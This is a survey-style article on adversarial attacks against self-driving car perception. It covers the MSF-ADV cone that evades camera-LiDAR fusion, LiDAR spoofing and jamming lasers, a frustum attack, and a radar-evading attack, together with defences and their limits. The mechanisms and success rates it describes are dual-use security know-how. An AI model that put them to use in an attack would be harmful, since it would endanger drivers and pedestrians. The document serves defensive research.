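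According to the paper, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) needs 7 metres to brake. That implies a deceleration of about 9 m/s², which is hard emergency braking. At the same deceleration, a car could stop within 3.5 metres only if it were travelling at about 28 km/h or less. At normal driving speeds, the software would have to detect the cone from much farther away than in the miniature test. Only the digital tests covered those longer distances with both sensors.

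### A simulated drive

A missed detection does not always lead to a collision. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK* that the car may still be far enough away to detect the object later, or that its tracking software may compensate for the missed detection. *SoK* is a survey whose co-authors include Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, who also co-wrote MSF-ADV. It also simulates attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The detector's error rates often did not match the car's actual behaviour.

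To test MSF-ADV, the researchers connected Apollo 5.0 to LGSVL, a driving simulator that generates camera and LiDAR data and models the car's movement. Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software drove the simulated car along a single-lane road at 30 km/h, with a cone in its path. The car hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs, but stopped in time in all 100 runs with a normal cone.

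According to the logs, both networks missed the adversarial cone in every frame, so the tracking software had no detections to work with. The concern about occasional detections therefore does not apply to the simulated road. The cone came from the earlier tests on KITTI scenes, which suggests that the attack did not depend on one particular background.

However, all 100 runs repeated a single scenario. The road and the speed stayed the same, and the car's path varied only slightly because of random effects and message delays in the simulator. The perfect score therefore does not establish a collision rate for other roads, weather or traffic. The sensors were also simulated and may lack some of the noise of a real camera and LiDAR. The researchers counted contact with the cone as a collision, so the result does not show how much damage an impact would cause.

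### Real cars, unknown software and neural fusion

Cao and colleagues, citing cost and safety, did not test a full-size object on a self-driving car that used both sensors. Their road test used a full-size object and a real car, but a person drove, and the paper has no camera results from that test. The miniature test used both real sensors but no car. Only the simulation connected the missed detections to a driving decision.

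The attack is also mainly white-box. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows both networks and has already recorded camera and LiDAR data on the target road. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeat the assumption of full knowledge in *Demo*, a later summary. That assumption is realistic for Apollo and Autoware.AI, whose code is public, but an attacker would have to obtain or reconstruct the software of a commercial robotaxi. The attack was much weaker without gradients. The genetic algorithm had a success rate of only 9%, even though it could still read the networks' confidence values. On the project page, Cao and colleagues note that a longer search might do better.

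Finally, Cao and colleagues tested only rule-based fusion. A neural network that merges camera and LiDAR data before producing any detections might detect the object by combining weak evidence that two separate detectors would each discard. They designed their optimisation to work with this kind of fusion too, but left testing it to future work.

Another group tested a related attack on such a system in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021). They placed a simulated object on the roofs of cars in recorded scenes and tried to make the detector miss the cars or report false ones. They optimised the object's shape and colours, and used one object for all cars and scenes in a dataset. The attack succeeded in 35% of cases on KITTI and 50% on a larger dataset, compared with 8% and 9% for objects with random shapes and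 colours.

These rates are much lower than those of MSF-ADV, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Tu and colleagues had to hide whole cars with one object that worked everywhere, while MSF-ADV hid the object itself and could adapt it to a known road. Tu and colleagues also used colour, which they consider crucial for fooling the camera side, and they criticise an earlier, 2020 version of MSF-ADV for changing only the shape. The 2021 cones succeeded without it, so colour is not always necessary, at least for small objects and separate detectors.

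Tu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether neural fusion is safer by design. Against a detector that used only LiDAR, a comparable attack succeeded in about 33% of cases on both datasets. Adding the camera therefore brought no clear benefit on KITTI and made the detector more vulnerable on the larger dataset. An object they optimised against the camera input alone worked almost as well as one optimised against both inputs. An object optimised against the LiDAR input alone succeeded in only 10% of cases on KITTI and 15% on the larger dataset.

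## Defences, objections and later tests, 2020 to 2026

In the MSF-ADV paper, Cao, Liu and seven co-authors argue that extra sensors cannot replace robust models. If an object exploits a weakness in every network, the fusion step has no detections to combine, so a lasting fix has to make the networks harder to fool.

### Repairing the networks

Most existing defences protect image classifiers against digital changes, and Cao and colleagues knew of none for adversarial objects aimed at several sensors, so they tested several known methods that were easy to adapt.

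One group of defences degrades the sensor data before the network processes it, which may destroy the finely tuned details of an attack while leaving the object recognisable. Of the four methods tested, median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours, worked best. It cut the adversarial cone's success rate against the Apollo 5.5 networks to 66%, and the networks still detected the normal cone as often as before. As the filtering grew stronger, all four methods eventually made the networks miss even the normal cone.

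The researchers also retrained a network on adversarial objects. Baidu doesn't release the training data for Apollo's models, so they could do this only for YOLO v3, the camera network. Retraining reduced an adversarial bench's success rate to 69% against YOLO v3 combined with Apollo's LiDAR network. They then tried adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the network throughout its training. Because each attack involves rendering the object and running two networks, they limited each attack to two optimisation steps. After 900 passes through the training data, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. They suspect that two steps were too few to produce effective adversarial objects.

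The researchers retrained only the camera network, although the attack had to fool both networks, so the experiments don't show how well a system would do if its developer retrained both with more computing power. The 66% for median smoothing is probably too optimistic, because the researchers did not adapt their attack to the filters. They note that attackers who plan for such filters are known to bypass all four.

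### Objections and replies

On their project page, Cao and colleagues respond to a common objection, that automatic emergency braking would stop the car even if the main software missed the cone. They reply that such systems often fail, citing tests by the American motoring organisation AAA in which the systems on popular cars failed 60% of the time, and that a following car could hit one that stops suddenly. But a brake that worked 40% of the time would still prevent many collisions. The modules they list for their simulated drive include no separate emergency brake, so the 100 collisions in 100 runs don't show that the attack would succeed against a car that has one.

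Another objection is that an attacker could throw a rock instead. Cao and colleagues respond that a rock endangers human drivers too, so it reveals no flaw in the software, whereas a person would notice the adversarial cone. They add that an attacker could fill the cone with granite or put nails behind it. Their response explains why security researchers study the attack, but someone who only wants to cause a crash has little reason to run an optimiser. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, suggested damaging the reputation of self-driving services as a more specific motive for their laser attack.

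Critics can also point out that commercial vehicles run different models. Cao and colleagues concede that, without access to the software, they cannot tell whether those vehicles are vulnerable, though they expect any design based on similar neural networks to be susceptible. They notified 31 companies that develop or test self-driving vehicles. By May 18, 2021, 19 had replied, but most of these were still investigating whether the attack affected them, so the replies did not establish whether it works on commercial systems.

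### Adding radar

Radar measures distance with radio waves, so it might detect an object that cameras and LiDAR miss. Cao and colleagues left radar out of their study because none of the ten fusion designs they found at leading conferences from 2017 to 2019 used it. They expected radar to make an attack harder but not impossible, since an object's shape also affects radar echoes and radar detectors use neural networks too.

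Three years later, another group, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), attacked camera, LiDAR and radar at once in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. They used pieces of cardboard covered with metal foil and a colour patch. The colour pattern misleads the camera network, and the smooth metal weakens the radar signal that returns from the car behind it. For LiDAR, the objects' positions matter more than their exact shape. Two of these objects, carried by drones near a target car, continuously hid it from a Lincoln MKZ equipped with all three sensors. As in the MSF-ADV tests, one sensor was enough for a detection, so a successful attack had to defeat all three.

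This result supports the claim that adding a sensor does not by itself stop an attack. It also goes beyond the 2021 experiments by hiding a full-size car from real sensors on a vehicle. It doesn't show that the MSF-ADV cone would evade radar, because the foil and colour patch work differently from a change of shape. An attacker also has to keep drones in the right places, whereas a cone can be left on the road.

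Cheaper systems often combine only cameras and radar. In *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated most camera-radar fusion methods only in benign driving conditions.

### Checking whether an obstacle blocks the light

False obstacles made by lasers don't block light, which allows a different kind of defence. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) used this fact in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, after testing how far the 2019 laser attack generalised. They created 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none worked on PointPillars or on PointRCNN, which processes individual points instead of a grid, so the original attack was weak evidence about LiDAR detectors in general.

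The researchers then found that all three detectors shared the weakness behind the 2019 attack. A car a few metres ahead normally returns about 2,000 points, but a car that is partly hidden behind another may return very few. The detectors recognised such sparse clusters as cars even when nothing stood in front of them. Sun and colleagues simulated the points that partly hidden cars would return and inserted these patterns into KITTI scans, in open space 5 to 8 metres ahead. With 60 points, they fooled each detector more than 80% of the time without knowing its internals.

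Retraining again helped only modestly. When the researchers added such patterns to the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN. Both detectors also became more than 10% worse at finding the hardest real objects.

A separate check called CARLO worked much better. A LiDAR beam travels through empty space until it hits something, so everything between the sensor and a recorded point must be empty. For each box $B$ that the detector reports, CARLO divides the space inside into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates

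$$f = \frac{\text{cells in } B \text{ known to be empty}}{\text{all cells in } B}$$

A real car stops most beams at its near side, so the LiDAR cannot tell whether the space behind that surface is empty, and $f$ is low. A false car made of 60 points lets most beams through, which makes $f$ high. Calculating $f$ takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, too long for regular use. CARLO therefore starts with a faster measure:

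$$g = \frac{\text{points behind } B}{\text{all points in the beams aimed at } B}$$

If many beams continue past the box, it is probably empty. CARLO calculates $f$ only when $g$ is inconclusive, which cuts the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects CARLO flagged were false, and the few real vehicles it flagged were at least 40 metres away. An attack designed to evade CARLO by shrinking the detected box failed. Sun and colleagues then built SVF, a network that first labels the points from the LiDAR's viewpoint, where it is easier to tell whether one object hides another. SVF reduced the success rate to 2.3%.

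SVF supports the 2021 argument that better models can help, while CARLO shows that a simple physical rule outside the network can do almost as well. Neither result applies to the MSF-ADV cone, which is solid and blocks beams as any real object would. CARLO can also only check boxes the detector has already reported.

### How attackers got around the check

CARLO depends on the attacker not being able to inject enough false points to imitate a whole car, and Sun and colleagues assumed a limit of 200. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the laser device's optics and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points into a Velodyne VLP-16, the LiDAR used in most earlier studies. That is enough to reproduce the whole visible surface of a nearby car. An attacker with this device no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the network, because the false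 points resemble those of a real vehicle.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, from a group at Duke University, describes an attack that gets around both CARLO and sensor fusion. Earlier laser attacks could not disrupt systems that combined LiDAR with a camera, because the camera image showed no car where the false points appeared. The frustum attack places the false points along the camera's line of sight to a real car, so they match that car's box in the image even though they are nearer or farther away. According to the paper, the attack compromised six perception architectures, three of which used both sensors, and evaded CARLO, SVF and a third defence, ShadowCatcher. This supports the 2021 conclusion about fusion with an attack that leaves the camera alone.

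### Newer LiDARs

The success of laser attacks also depends on the sensor. Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs and could inject a pattern of their choice into only one, the VLP-16. Many newer models randomly vary the time between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will leave, and the false points appear at the wrong distances. Other models use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send pairs of pulses with a particular spacing and reject echoes without it. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other.

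The researchers modelled the effect of random timing on the PointPillars detector in simulated road scenes. For a version trained on Apollo's data, the success rate for inserting false cars fell from 88% to an average of 10%. For a version trained on nuScenes, another driving dataset, it stayed at 100%. That version recognised a car from as few as 10 points, which helps it find partly hidden cars but also makes it easy to fool with false ones. The versions that resisted false cars best were among the easiest to attack by hiding real cars, so making a detector more robust against one attack can make it less robust against another.

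Sato and colleagues developed an attack that removes objects without needing timing information. Their laser fires a million pulses a second at the LiDAR, so a false echo interferes with nearly every measurement. Because light travels 300 metres between pulses, each affected point appears at a random distance of up to 150 metres. In a test with real vehicles, five cars disappeared from the output of Apollo's PointPillars detector for more than 10 seconds.

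The researchers then simulated the attack on a car that Apollo 7.0 was driving at 40 km/h towards a parked sedan. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs for each distance at which the attack began.

| LiDAR | Protection | 10 m | 15 m | 18 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | none | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Helios | random timing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
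| XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random timing, which had worked against false cars, did not prevent these collisions. Fingerprinting prevented all of them, although the attack could still hide the sedan from a detector in up to 32% of cases. Apollo's tracking software probably kept track of the sedan through these gaps in detection, as it might for an object that LiDAR-Adv hides in only some frames.

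Stronger fingerprints would need more pulses per measurement, but eye-safety rules limit the total power of the laser. If a LiDAR splits that power among $N$ pulses, its range shrinks roughly by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so four pulses would halve the range.

### A laser attack on a moving car

Earlier laser attacks on moving vehicles had been demonstrated only at speeds up to 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a roadside device that locates a LiDAR by its infrared light and uses a motor to keep the attack laser aimed at the sensor. They tested the device on a private road against a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from 110 metres away. A person drove the car, and a pedestrian stood 2 metres from the lane.

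At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from a detector using a Livox Horizon LiDAR in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away. That is the car's braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. The result is convincing because, without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 20 and 40 metres. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

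Sato and colleagues also developed a version of the attack that defeats pulse fingerprinting. Firing the laser faster makes it more likely that two false pulses will have the right spacing, but it also overheats the laser. The new version uses partial knowledge of the LiDAR's scanning pattern to let the laser cool while the LiDAR is facing elsewhere. With a stationary XT32, the LiDAR model that had prevented every simulated collision, the new version hid a car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

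The road test of this version gave less clear results. Against a Hesai AT128 at 60 km/h, the attack succeeded in every frame beyond 40 metres but in only 50% of frames between 20 and 30 metres. In that range, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the laser had no measurable effect there. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses.

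Finally, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware.AI, which used a VLP-32c lidar sensor. Without the laser, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. With the laser, it drove into the dummy at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle stop while it was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. They describe these as the first laser attacks on a vehicle under the control of driving software.

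The crash strengthens the case that LiDAR attacks can endanger a real vehicle, but it also shows a limit of the argument for robust models. In this test, Autoware.AI found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. The vehicle hit the dummy because the laser had removed most of the dummy's points, and a better network cannot reliably detect an object that is missing from its data.

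The attack scatters points at random, a pattern that Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognise. They recommend that the car slow down when it detects this pattern, as a human driver would when unsure. Recovering the hidden objects is harder, because the jammed point cloud is close to random noise.

The method in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) rebuilds the scene from the full waveform of the light reaching the sensor, which contains more information than the final point cloud.

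Laser attacks can also make a car misjudge its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false points to disrupt software that locates a vehicle by matching successive LiDAR scans. Their defence compares the software's estimate with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle. An added sensor can be an effective check if the attack does not affect it, which was the original reason for trusting sensor fusion.

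### The state of the research in 2026

Most of the field still lacks tests as realistic as the 2025 crash. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 papers and found that most used recorded data or simulation to evaluate attacks, and only some included physical tests. Attacks on LiDAR and radar usually assumed white-box knowledge, as LiDAR-Adv and MSF-ADV did, while black-box attacks mostly targeted cameras. Only 16 of the papers proposed defences for systems with several sensors. Khan and colleagues call for controlled trials on test tracks, or experiments that connect real sensors and computers to a simulated road.
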